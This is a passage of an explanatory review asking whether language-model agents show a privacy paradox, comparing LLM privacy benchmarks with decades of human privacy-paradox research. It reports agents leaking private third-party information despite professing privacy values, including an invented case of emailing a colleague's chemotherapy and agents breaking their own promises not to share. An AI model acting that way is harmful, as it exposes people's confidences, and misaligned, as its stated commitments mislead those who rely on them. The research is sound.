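# Do language models show a privacy paradox? Stated privacy values and what agents disclose

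## What it would mean for a language model to have a privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the claimed mismatch between how much people say they care about privacy and how much personal information they give away. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015), a review of the research, traces the phrase to a 2001 study of online shoppers. Scholars still dispute whether the mismatch is real. Language models now give answers about privacy that most people would approve of, and they also handle mail, calendars and web forms for their users and determine what information is passed on. Anyone who relies on a model's answers about privacy needs to know whether they predict what it will disclose.

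Suppose a manager asks a language model whether an employee's medical details should stay private. The model says yes, and that only people with a proper need should see them. The next morning the manager connects the same model to a mailbox and a calendar and tells it to let the team know that Thursday's meeting is moving to Friday. In the calendar, the model finds a note that Maria has chemotherapy on Thursday and mentioned it in confidence. It then emails eight people that the meeting is moving because of her chemotherapy, although they only needed the new date.

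A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and further training turns those continuations into useful answers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools such as email, a calendar or a browser. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), who built the test *PrivacyLens* for such agents, describe the process as a chain. A user gives an instruction, the model issues a command and the tool returns a result, and the last two steps repeat until a final action completes the task. In the invented case, the final action is sending the email. Disclosure means passing personal information to a recipient, and it happens at this final step when the email includes personal information the agent picked up along the way. An action that reveals a fact without stating it also counts as disclosure.

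Research on people distinguishes privacy concern, attitude, intention and behaviour, which everyday talk of "caring about privacy" runs together. Privacy concern is how much someone worries about the collection and use of personal information, usually in general. An attitude is an evaluation of one particular behaviour, such as telling a team about a colleague's illness. Kokolakis calls these two fundamentally different, though closely related. Intention is what a person plans to do, and behaviour is what the person does. In one standard psychological model, summarised in *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, intention drives behaviour and is shaped by attitude, other people's expectations and how much control the person feels. People may not intend to do what they view favourably, or may not do what they intend. The answer to the manager's question was close to an attitude, the email was behaviour,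 and nobody asked about intention. For a language model, these words describe kinds of output, and using them does not require believing that the model worries.

### Four ways to profess a value

A professed value is any statement in which a model presents privacy as important. Researchers have collected such statements in four forms: questionnaire answers, rankings of values, judgements about cases, and promises made during a task.

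A questionnaire is the measure furthest from behaviour. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) asked ten models, a hundred times each, to rate their agreement with a standard set of items on internet privacy on a scale from 1 to 7. Average scores ran from 5.13 for Amazon Titan to 6.43 for GPT-4, against a human benchmark of 5.84. But the items were written for people. One reads "It bothers me to give personal information to so many online companies", and a model has no address or phone number of its own to give. A high score may show only that the model reproduces what a careful person would answer. The study also measured "action" with a questionnaire, about accepting data sharing for public health, which by the definitions above is closer to intention than to behaviour.

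In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew sixteen values from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between every pair, in both orders and five wordings. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each offering two actions supported by different values, and scored each value by how often the models chose the actions it supported. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked directly, but it came first in their choices on the dilemmas. This is the reverse of the human paradox, in which people say they value privacy more than their behaviour suggests.

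Economists would call the first ranking a stated preference, what someone says they rank higher, and the second a revealed preference, what an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, treating their decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed preferences. "Revealed" is a generous term here, because a model that picks option A in a written dilemma hasn't sent anything to anyone. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring models to perform the tasks they chose.

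Whether models appear to act on their stated values can also depend on which answers they are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on 24 models and varied the permitted answers. When models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much better. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could decline to choose in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

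A judgement question is closer to the act of disclosure because it asks whether a specific disclosure would be acceptable. Shao and colleagues name a sender, a recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information and the means of sharing it, then ask the model to approve or refuse. They also run the same case with the model as an agent and compute a leakage rate, the share of test cases in which the agent discloses information it should have withheld. The two results can differ widely. GPT-4 judged 98% of cases correctly but leaked information in 26%. Using the same case for both measures is an advantage over questionnaires. But the correct answer to all 493 cases is "no", so a model that refused everything would get a perfect judgement score even if it couldn't tell good disclosures from bad ones.

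Of the ways a model can state a privacy value, a promise made during a task is the closest to the act of disclosure. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, had agents learn a private fact on one website and then complete an errand on another, under a standing instruction to tell no website about the user's personal details. The second site offered a general option and others that matched particular facts, such as a help guide for one subscription plan. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned. In 56.7% of those sessions, it then clicked the option that gave the fact away. The figure for the remaining sessions works out at about 62%, so agents that made the promise disclosed the fact only slightly less often. Four of the six models dated from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6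 Luna. Because the disclosure was a click, an agent could keep its promise literally by typing nothing private and still reveal the fact.

### Level gap and predictive relation

The complaint that models state privacy values but leak private information anyway contains two separate claims. The first is that there is a level gap, meaning that average concern and average disclosure are both high. The second is about the predictive relation, meaning whether models that state more concern disclose less, regardless of the averages. Five imaginary models show how one claim can be true without the other.

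| Stated concern (out of 7) | Leakage rate, in the same order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6, 6.8 | 50%, 45%, 40%, 35%, 30% | −1 |
| 6.0, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6, 6.8 | 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 50% | 0 |
| 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 50%, 45%, 40%, 35%, 30% | undefined |

In the top row, average concern is 6.4 and average leakage is 40%, which most people would call a large level gap. Yet concern predicts leakage perfectly, with every extra 0.2 points of concern matching a drop of five percentage points in leakage. A hospital could pick the least leaky of the five models from the questionnaire alone. The middle row has the same averages, and so the same level gap, but concern has no linear relationship with leakage. In the bottom row, every model gives the same near-perfect answer. A correlation divides by the spread of each variable, and the spread of concern here is zero, so the correlation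 is undefined and concern can't predict leakage, however much the models differ in what they disclose.

Real data include a case like the one in the bottom row. Chen and colleagues could not estimate the relation for two of their ten models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and they attribute such failures to answers that barely varied or that varied together. They rightly treat both models as unmeasured.

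The imaginary example compares models with one another, whereas Chen and colleagues compared repeated runs of a single model to see whether runs that showed more stated concern also showed less acceptance of sharing. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, make the same distinction for people, separating being more concerned than others from being more concerned than usual. A relation between concern and sharing at one level may not hold at the other.

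One difficulty is particular to the level gap. Concern is scored out of 7 and leakage is measured in per cent, so someone has to decide how much disclosure a score of 6.4 permits. Chen and colleagues add that one act can involve several values. A person who shares health data in an epidemic may act against a privacy concern but in line with a wish to help others, so whether the evaluator finds a gap depends on which value the act is compared with.

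### When a disclosure is a breach

Most tests of agents' privacy borrow from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. On this view, privacy is different from secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that tenants who show a landlord their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings lose no privacy, because these flows of information are appropriate.

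A norm of this kind has five parameters, and Nissenbaum holds that a description which leaves one out is ambiguous. In the invented case they take these values:

- The subject, the person the information is about, is Maria.
- The sender is the manager, acting through the agent.
- The recipient is the team of eight.
- The information type is a medical treatment.
- The transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves, is confidence: Maria told the manager on the understanding that it would go no further.

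Changing a single value can change the verdict. If Maria had asked the manager to tell the team, the transmission principle would have been consent, and the same email would have been unobjectionable. Other transmission principles include a legal requirement, a sale, and reciprocity, where each side can see the other. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to explain what is wrong with a camera in a public square. Passers-by could be seen without the camera too, but with it they can no longer see who is looking.

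*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out a procedure for judging an information flow. The evaluator identifies the setting, fills in the five parameters and compares the result with the setting's norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, or if no norm covers it, the evaluator weighs the interests of those affected, wider moral and political principles, and the purposes of the setting. Confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine, for example, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. The same purposes can also favour disclosure, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

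In the invented case, the model's answer that "medical details should stay private" specifies an information type and perhaps a subject, but no recipient or transmission principle. Taken literally, it is false, since Maria's oncologist needs the details. It was a sensible reply to an underspecified question, and part of the apparent contradiction may come from the question. The email is still a breach, because it shared something Maria had said in confidence with people who did not need to know it. Since some sharing is appropriate, counting everything an agent passes on does not measure its failings. A leakage rate avoids this problem by counting only information the agent should have withheld, but it then depends on the norms the test's designers chose.

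### How a model differs from a human respondent

The human privacy paradox is about people who give away their own information. A shopper who gives a phone number for a discount gets the discount and may later get unwanted calls. An agent usually discloses information about someone else, either its user or a third party, and bears no harm itself. In the invented case, the harm falls on Maria, who never used the model, and some of the embarrassment falls on the manager. Explanations of human disclosure based on people weighing harms and benefits to themselves therefore have to be revised before they can apply to an agent, which has neither in the ordinary sense.

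A model can also imitate a respondent, and the term "privacy paradox" can then be misleading. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses it for the finding that many models simulating particular people predicted a person's choices less well from that person's privacy attitudes alone than from the person's past experiences alone. This finding concerns the simulated person and doesn't show whether the model itself discloses what it calls private.

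The human privacy paradox has four rival explanations. The first is that the contradiction is real, and people act against a value they hold. The second, which Kokolakis traces to the economist Alessandro Acquisti, is that people mean what they say but have limited foresight, so they let an immediate benefit outweigh a distant and uncertain risk. The third, the social-contract account, is that people disclose on the understanding that the recipient will respect the norms of the setting, so they can share a lot and still care about privacy a great deal. The fourth, the measurement account, attributes the gap to studies that ask about privacy in general but record much more specific behavior, often measuring both too noisily to detect a modest relation.

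## Evidence that people disclose more than their stated concern suggests

The term "privacy paradox" began with supermarket loyalty cards. *Studying the Internet Experience* (Brown, 2001) reports interviews with about a dozen online shoppers in south-west England. Brown worked at a Hewlett-Packard laboratory that was looking for new product ideas. The shoppers disliked companies tracking them, and some mentioned Big Brother. Yet all but one had a loyalty card, which gives a shop a record of purchases in return for small discounts. When Brown asked one shopper whether the tracking was a worry, the shopper said, "Yes, but I want freebies".

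This is thin evidence. Brown measured neither concern nor disclosure, and the interviews couldn't show whether more worried shoppers used loyalty cards less, because nearly everyone had one. At most, they suggest a level gap. Brown also doubted that the paradox was deep and offered three possible explanations. Shoppers might object more to losing control of their details than to disclosing them, or they might think a record of their groceries too trivial to matter. They might also voice concern because they feel a reasonable person should, much as some voters hide their real intentions from pollsters.

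The term "privacy paradox" has covered three different problems. Brown used it for a conflict between values and habits, in shoppers who knew the shop was watching. In 2006 Barnes applied it to teenagers on social networks, who freely posted personal information and were then surprised to find their parents reading it because they had misjudged their audience. A year later Norberg, Horne and Horne, whom Kokolakis credits with the term alongside Brown, used it for the relationship between what people intend to disclose and what they do disclose, where the problem is a failure to carry out a plan.

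### Worried people who disclose anyway

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) measured this mismatch in an experiment in Berlin in December 2000. The study recruited 206 people, nearly all of them students, to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket. One in ten, chosen by lottery, won the right to buy at 60% off. Before shopping, participants filled in a questionnaire about privacy and then signed one of two privacy statements. One listed their rights under European law, and the other warned that their data would go to an anonymous organisation and that its use after that was unknown.

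In the shop, an animated assistant called Luci asked shoppers for their home address without saying why, then offered them 56 multiple-choice questions. Some were about the product, but others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic or conceited the shoppers thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button, and the experimenters had said they would prefer a refusal to a lie.

The 171 shoppers in the final analysis answered about 86% of the questions, and only three avoided the dialogue altogether. The harsher privacy statement had no detectable effect on how much they told Luci. The researchers sorted the shoppers into four groups by their earlier questionnaire answers and scored how much each person disclosed. Answers counted for more if a separate panel had found the question illegitimate, unimportant or hard to answer.

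| Group, by questionnaire | People | Gave home address | Highest disclosure band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 27 (64%) | 42 (100%) |
| Concerned about profiling | 45 | 16 (36%) | 35 (78%) |
| Concerned about identity | 34 | 8 (24%) | 33 (97%) |
| "Privacy fundamentalists" | 50 | 13 (26%) | 39 (78%) |

The gap between stated concern and disclosure is large. A quarter of the privacy fundamentalists, the people most worried about privacy, gave their home address to a shop that had offered no reason for wanting it, and most of them were in the highest band for disclosure. But concern did predict behaviour. Marginally concerned shoppers gave their address about two and a half times as often as the fundamentalists, and the differences between the groups' disclosure scores were statistically significant. The type of concern also mattered. Most people who minded revealing their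 identity withheld their address but then chatted freely, while people who minded profiling were more guarded in the chat. Later summaries tend to omit these differences. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites the experiment for the claim that people with high and low concern disclosed the same amount, which the table above does not support.

Better evidence of a failed prediction comes from Facebook's early years, when it served only colleges and high schools. In *Imagined Communities*, Acquisti and Gross (2006) surveyed 294 people at an American university, most of them students. To hide the survey's subject, they mixed the privacy questions with others on terrorism, the economy and same-sex marriage. On average, respondents rated privacy policy 5.4 out of 7 for importance, above the threat of terrorism. Yet about 90% of the undergraduates most concerned about threats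 to their privacy had joined Facebook. Among respondents who gave the highest score for worry about a stranger knowing their address and class schedule, almost 16% had posted both.

Acquisti and Gross also found "little or no relation" between members' privacy attitudes and whether they posted a birthday, a mobile number, a partner's name or their sexual orientation. This study therefore shows both that members disclosed more than their stated concern suggests and that their attitudes did not reliably predict what they disclosed, but both findings have limits. With a sample of about 200 members, the study could have missed real differences, and the share of members who posted their politics, partner and orientation together did fall as worry about exposure rose. The 16% figure also means that about 84% of the most worried respondents withheld at least one of the two details.

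Concern also had some influence on who joined the network. In a regression that controlled for age, sex and undergraduate status, the coefficient on average privacy concern was −0.515, which means each extra point of concern was associated with about 40% lower odds of membership. The effect came from staff and older students, and it disappeared when Acquisti and Gross looked at undergraduates alone. More than three-quarters of the university's undergraduates were already on the network, so staying away would have cut a worried student off from much of college life.

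### Broken intentions and small rewards

In both of these studies, someone has to judge how much disclosure a given level of worry allows. Norberg, Horne and Horne avoided this problem by asking people which pieces of personal information they would be willing to give, then arranging for someone to ask for the same pieces weeks later. People gave more than they had said they would. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, cite the study as a case where even specific intentions did not match behaviour. This matters because people's behaviour is often defended as consistent on the grounds that general worries were never meant to govern particular acts. A companion paper, *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior* (Norberg and Horne, 2007), adds that people who dislike providing information will provide it "for no apparent benefit".

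This is the clearest gap in the early literature between how much people planned to disclose and how much they did. It is weaker evidence on whether plans predict disclosure, because people can all disclose more than they planned and still rank in the same order from most to least guarded.

Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) tested how small a reward would persuade people to disclose personal data. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, they let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from either of two branches of one retailer. The order forms were side by side, and both required a name, postal address and email address. The Frankfurt form also required monthly income and date of birth, while the Cologne form required a favourite colour and year of birth. Choosing Cologne took no extra time and did not delay delivery.

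Only 74 students bought anything. When Frankfurt was one euro cheaper, it made 39 of the 42 sales. Those buyers may have simply preferred to save the euro, but when the prices were equal, 15 students still bought from Frankfurt and 17 from Cologne. In a questionnaire afterwards, 95% of the participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Of the 15 students who bought from Frankfurt at equal prices, 13 gave its privacy practices a clearly positive or negative rating, and all 13 were dissatisfied.

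The equal-price result is the best evidence here for a real contradiction, because these buyers gained nothing in return for their income details. But it is very small. Only eight of the 15 said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, so only their behaviour needs explaining. Stated reluctance was also related to choice across all the equal-price buyers. Of the 25 who were more reluctant to reveal their income, 17 chose Cologne, and none of the other seven did. These counts are a reason to doubt Beresford and colleagues' suggestion that one could dismiss the stated dissatisfaction as uninformative because it is uncorrelated with choices. However, the students answered after buying, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done.

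Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were choosing digital wallets to receive $100 each in Bitcoin. The researchers offered one group a free pizza for disclosing three friends' email addresses, and an "overwhelming majority" took it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the version in *MIS Quarterly*, concludes that consumers who say they care about privacy readily give up private data for convenience, small incentives or reassurance that has no bearing on the risk.

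The pizza result shows a level gap, but on its own it can't show much about whether stated concern predicts disclosure, because almost everyone accepted and there was little variation to explain. Unlike in the other experiments, the students were giving away their friends' information. Someone might guard their own address but readily pass on a friend's, so the choice reveals how much students cared about other people's privacy, or perhaps how harmless they thought an email address was. Because the information was about someone else, this study is also the closest of these to the situation of an AI agent, which mostly handles other people's information.

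### From behaviour to "true" preference

When people say one thing and do another, economists in one tradition take their behaviour to show what they really want, because choices have consequences that mere talk doesn't. On this view, a student who reveals their income to save a euro must value keeping it secret at less than a euro. Researchers can also use such choices to put prices on personal information. Kokolakis reports one study in which internet users valued their browsing history at about seven euros.

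Cofone quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1980 that when people deal voluntarily in a competitive market, "the efficient amount of information will be provided", given their tastes for knowledge and privacy. On this view, the state has no reason to step in. Colnago and colleagues describe the modern form of the argument, which is that people evidently don't care much about privacy, so regulation is unwarranted. They reject it because even people who do care face obstacles to getting the privacy they want.

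Susan Athey, who has also consulted for Microsoft, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that, in her observation, firms do not generally win customers by improving their privacy policies. Spiekermann and colleagues found their own results alarming, but still advised marketers that fears of intruding on customers with more personal questions "seem unfounded". They added that companies should not count on their customers staying ignorant.

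If only behaviour shows what people value, there is no paradox, because the survey answers never expressed a real value for people to act against. The contradiction is real only if the stated concern is also taken seriously. The experiments are compatible with both readings, and choosing between them depends on further assumptions.

The economists' reading assumes that people know what they are choosing. Athey herself points out that the usual model of fully informed consumers fails when people don't take time to evaluate their options. Luci's customers who signed the harsher statement couldn't have known much even if they had tried, because it stated that the uses of their data were unknown. Their answers therefore can't show a considered judgment about consequences that nobody had described to them.

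It also assumes that a choice reflects only how much someone values privacy. An undergraduate who joined Facebook got access to most of the college. Joining shows that the student valued this access more than the privacy they gave up, not that they placed no value on privacy. The DVD experiment comes closest to isolating privacy from other benefits, and its buyers split almost evenly.

Finally, the inference works only if people have one stable ranking of preferences. In an experiment that Cofone describes, participants on average wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. The typical ratio for other goods is about three. People will therefore appear to value privacy much more when they are selling their data than when they are asked to pay to protect it. Someone who gives in to an immediate reward and later regrets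 it has no stable ranking either. Beresford and colleagues concede that if the students' dissatisfaction was sincere, their behaviour did not fit revealed-preference theory at all.

### The prediction for a language model

If the contradiction between stated privacy concern and behavior is real and extends to language models, they should profess strong privacy values but not follow them when disclosing information. The weaker version of this claim predicts only that models disclose more overall than their stated values suggest. The stronger version also predicts that models professing more concern will leak just as much as the others. Studies of humans provide good evidence for the weaker version and much less for the stronger, which rests mainly on the Facebook survey.

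The experiments also suggest that if an agent's stated values have little effect on what it does, a small gain in convenience should be enough to make it disclose information, as one euro was in Berlin. That gain might be a clearer email or one fewer question to the user. A stricter privacy notice should then make little difference, as was the case with Luci.

The idea of a hidden true preference is harder to apply to language models, because an agent receives no reward like the euro or the pizza for disclosing a secret. Brown's suggestion that people voice concern to appear reasonable is easier to apply. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, but training a model to give approved answers about privacy may not change what it does with a mailbox. If this explanation is right, nearly every model should profess high concern, and leakage should vary independently of that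 concern. If models that profess stronger privacy values consistently leaked less, that would count against it.

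## The view that limited foresight and attention explain the gap

People can worry about privacy and still disclose personal information, without contradicting themselves, if they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. Researchers call this trade-off the "privacy calculus". Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a version of it on 369 people. Privacy concern made them less willing to give the information needed to buy online, but trust in the internet and personal interest could together outweigh that concern.

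The study measured people's intentions, so it doesn't show whether they weigh benefits against privacy risks in the same way when they act. The idea that people do this weighing is also hard to refute from behaviour alone, because a defender can always reply that the benefit must have seemed larger. It is easier to test if researchers specify what the weighing involves and check whether people can do it.

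In *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, Acquisti (2004) lists what a fully rational person would need to know before each transaction: what keeping the information private is worth, what completing the transaction is worth, what each protective technology costs, and how likely it is to protect the information and to let the transaction go through. The person would then choose the option with the highest net value, which might be to forgo the transaction. Acquisti concludes that nobody could do this. People lack much of the information, they can't process all the information they have, and psychological biases would lead them astray even if they could.

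### What people don't know and don't think of

Bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon, is reasoning under limits of information, memory and computing power. People cope by using rules of thumb and simplified pictures of the world. In *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) looked for signs of bounded rationality in a survey of 119 people, most of them young and all with some higher education.

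Some of the respondents' mistakes came from missing information. When asked how likely it was that a stranger could uniquely identify someone from a date of birth, sex and zip code, more than two-thirds put the probability at 50% or less. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had estimated that these three facts may uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

When asked who else, besides the buyer and the merchant, has data about an online credit-card purchase, 34.5% of respondents answered "nobody". Presumably they all knew that a card company processes card payments. Acquisti and Grossklags suggest that they would have named the company if prompted, but did not think of it unprompted and might not during a real purchase either. People can therefore make privacy decisions without considering relevant facts they already know.

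In the same survey, 87.5% of the respondents most concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. Acquisti and Grossklags say this familiar mismatch does not imply irrationality or recklessness. Their survey found both ignorance and disclosure in one group of people, but it can't show that the ignorance caused the disclosure.

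### Present bias

Even a well-informed person may give too much weight to the present. Economists describe this with a formula that adds one term to the usual way of discounting the future:

U = u(now) + β Σ δᵏ u(k periods later)

Here u is the benefit or harm in a given period, and the sum runs over all later periods, k = 1, 2, 3, .... The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, slightly reduces the weight of a benefit or harm for each further period of delay. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all later periods by the same proportion. When β is 1, the person has no present bias.

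Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 might face a disclosure that brings a benefit of 5 immediately and a harm of 8 one period later. If they are surveyed well in advance, both the benefit and the harm lie in the future, so β halves both. The total is 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5, and the person honestly says they would refuse. At the moment of choice, β halves only the harm. The total is now 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so the person discloses, even though their beliefs about the risk haven't changed.

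This fits Norberg, Horne and Horne's finding that people gave more information than they had said they would weeks before. Stated concern can still predict disclosure. In the example, someone with the same β who expected a harm of 12 would refuse on both occasions, since 5 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. If everyone had the same β, present bias would make people disclose more than they planned, but those who expected more harm would still disclose less than others facing the same offer. Stated concern predicts disclosure less well if β differs between people, because a very worried person with a strong bias may then disclose what a mildly worried but patient person withholds.

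Acquisti also uses an invented example to show how delay can build up. In each of three periods, a person can pay for protection or risk an intrusion in the next period. The costs of protection and intrusion both rise over time.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | 5 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Expected cost of intrusion | – | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Someone without present bias pays 5 at once. Someone with β = 0.5 who is unaware of the bias compares 5 with half of 7 and decides to wait. In the second period they compare 6 with half of 9 and wait again, and in the third they compare 8 with half of 15 and wait once more. They end up exposed to the largest risk in the table, which they knew about from the start. Someone who is aware of the bias does somewhat better, because they realise in the second period that they would wait again in the third, so they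 pay 6. Acquisti concludes that more information won't be enough to protect people.

The direct evidence for present bias in privacy decisions is weaker than the theory. In Acquisti and Grossklags's survey, 44.0% of respondents discounted the future inconsistently and 39.6% did so consistently, but the test didn't involve privacy. More than half had joined a do-not-call list, which brings relief fairly soon, whereas 82.3% had never put an alert on their credit report, which guards against a theft that might happen later. Present bias would produce this pattern, but about a third of those without an alert didn't know they could have one.

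Cofone argues that uncertainty about risk explains privacy choices better than temptation does. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm offers $100 now or $130 in a year. The firm is equally likely to be sound, in which case it won't fail, or shaky, in which case it has a 50% chance of failing each year. It has a 75% chance of lasting the year, so the later payment is worth $97.50 on average, and a rational person takes the $100. If the firm delays both payments by a year, the $100 is worth $75 and the $130 is worth $81.25, so the same person prefers to wait. This looks like present bias, but the person won't change their mind a year later, because a firm that has survived that long is more likely to be sound, and waiting is still the better choice.

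Cofone's online field experiment tried to separate the two explanations by offering people precommitment, which helps against temptation, or flexibility, which helps when risks may become clearer later. Flexibility was more popular, and Cofone concludes that people are responding sensibly to a lack of information. This is good evidence against the idea that people know they are easily tempted and want to guard against it. It is weaker evidence against Acquisti's idea that people procrastinate without realizing it, because they wouldn't see any reason to choose precommitment either.

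### When more control leads to more disclosure

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested the role of attention more directly in *Misplaced Confidences*. Posting a fact online does no harm until other people read and use it, and the person who posted it has little control over that. But control over posting is easier to think about, so the researchers expected it to distract people from what might happen afterwards, much as drivers feel safer than airline passengers because they control the vehicle.

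In Brandimarte and colleagues' first experiment, 132 students answered a survey of 40 questions about their lives, supposedly to create profiles for a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile and the other that it would publish a random half. The lottery took some control away from the students, but it also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Even so, students facing the lottery answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the group certain of publication. The lottery also halved any benefit of having a profile, which might have made students less interested. But the experiment found evidence against this explanation, because the two groups showed no significant difference in how much they wrote in answer to open questions, which took more effort.

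The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students learned that only other students could visit the site, and others that faculty could too. Students were more guarded when faculty could visit, but the difference was smaller when publication was certain. Certainty about publication seems to have distracted students from who would be reading.

The third experiment increased people's control instead of reducing it. The 134 participants received ten yes-or-no questions about topics such as stealing, lying and drug use, and their answers might be published in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The second group could tick a single box to allow publication of all their answers, and the third had a box beside each question. The fourth had the single box plus separate boxes for gender, age and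 country of birth.

People could always keep an answer out of the bulletin by skipping the question, so the boxes mostly made an existing choice visible. Yet participants released more with a single box than with none, and the most with a box for each question. Every person in the two single-box groups agreed to publication. Everyone in the fourth group also released all three personal details, which made them easier to identify.

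The boxes reduced participants' reported privacy concern and increased what they disclosed, so these results don't show people acting against their stated concern, although they are often grouped with the privacy paradox. In Brandimarte and colleagues' analysis, the fall in concern accounts for between about an eighth and a quarter of the effect on disclosure. The problem was that both concern and disclosure responded to a cue with little bearing on the risk. If the effect replicates, someone's stated concern could predict their disclosure well in one setting and badly in another where the cues differ.

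### The price of an anonymous gift card

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, studied privacy choices using real money instead of questionnaires. Over three weekend days, research assistants at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh recruited 349 women for a short survey about spending, which was a pretext to give them a gift card. In the four main conditions, every shopper could have either an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to her name. The conditions differed only in how the researchers presented the choice.

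| How the shopper met the choice | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the $10 card, then could swap | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Chose freely, $10 card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Chose freely, $12 card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Received the $12 card, then could swap | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

Shoppers swapped cards by dropping one into a bin within arm's reach and taking another, so inconvenience can't explain much of the difference. Confusion can't either, because 95.7% of shoppers chose the anonymous card in a fifth condition, where it was also the more valuable one. Shoppers were more than five times as likely to end up with the anonymous card if they started with it. The order in which the researchers described the cards had a smaller and only marginally significant effect.

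This experiment is the source of the fivefold gap that Cofone reports between people's selling and buying prices for privacy. The calculation assumes that each shopper valued anonymity at either $2 or nothing. The average value is then $1.04 (0.52 × $2) among shoppers who started with the anonymous card and about $0.19 among those who started with the other card. The assumption affects the exact ratio but not the difference in choices. An economist who saw only the last row of the table would conclude that hardly anyone would pay $2 for privacy, while the first row suggests that half of shoppers would.

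The gift card study is weaker evidence about foresight. Acquisti and colleagues attribute the result to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Present bias wouldn't predict it, since every shopper faced the same benefits and risks at the same times. The study compared ways of presenting a choice rather than shoppers with different levels of concern, so it can't show whether stated concern predicted who kept the anonymous card.

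Acquisti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tsai and others that bears more directly on attention. Shoppers paid moderately more to buy from websites with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made the privacy information prominent.

### Are people's choices really so erratic?

If privacy choices depended entirely on framing and impulse, they should contradict one another. Lee and Weber's *Revealed Privacy Preferences* tests this with an experiment. Participants received reports on their own intelligence and body composition, then decided how many people would view each one. They made this decision repeatedly, with different trade-offs between the two reports, and any of their choices could determine who actually saw the reports. Lee and Weber tested whether each participant's choices fitted a single ranking of the options. Someone fails this test if, for example,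 their choices imply that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

By this standard, 63% of participants were consistent, which is similar to what researchers find for other kinds of choices. *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2023) reports a follow-up in which 94 people allocated losses of money. About 44% of them were perfectly consistent, so privacy choices were evidently no more inconsistent than financial ones.

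The appendix also contains evidence that stated attitudes are informative. Participants whose choices favoured privacy rated it more important in general than those who preferred a large audience. The second group also shared more on social networks in daily life, though not significantly more in exchange for money or services. The second group had only about 20 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but their direction counts against a complete separation of values and behaviour.

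Defenders of limited foresight have two replies, the first of which comes from the same experiment. Participants also put prices on sharing their reports, and only about a third were consistent across both the sharing and pricing tasks. Those who were inconsistent about viewers also tended to make costlier pricing mistakes. Many people can apparently rank privacy options sensibly but have trouble putting a price on them, as they must when a shop offers a discount for their data.

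The other reply is that people can be consistent without foresight. A person with β = 0.5 can choose consistently throughout one sitting and still choose differently from what they planned last month. Lee and Weber also removed most of the obstacles that Acquisti describes. Participants knew exactly what the reports contained and how many people would see them, and they had nothing else to think about, so they should have decided well even if the limited-attention account is right. The two sets of results fit together if most people have a fairly orderly preference about privacy, which they apply well when they are thinking about privacy and less well when they are busy buying something.

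### Task load and reminders in language models

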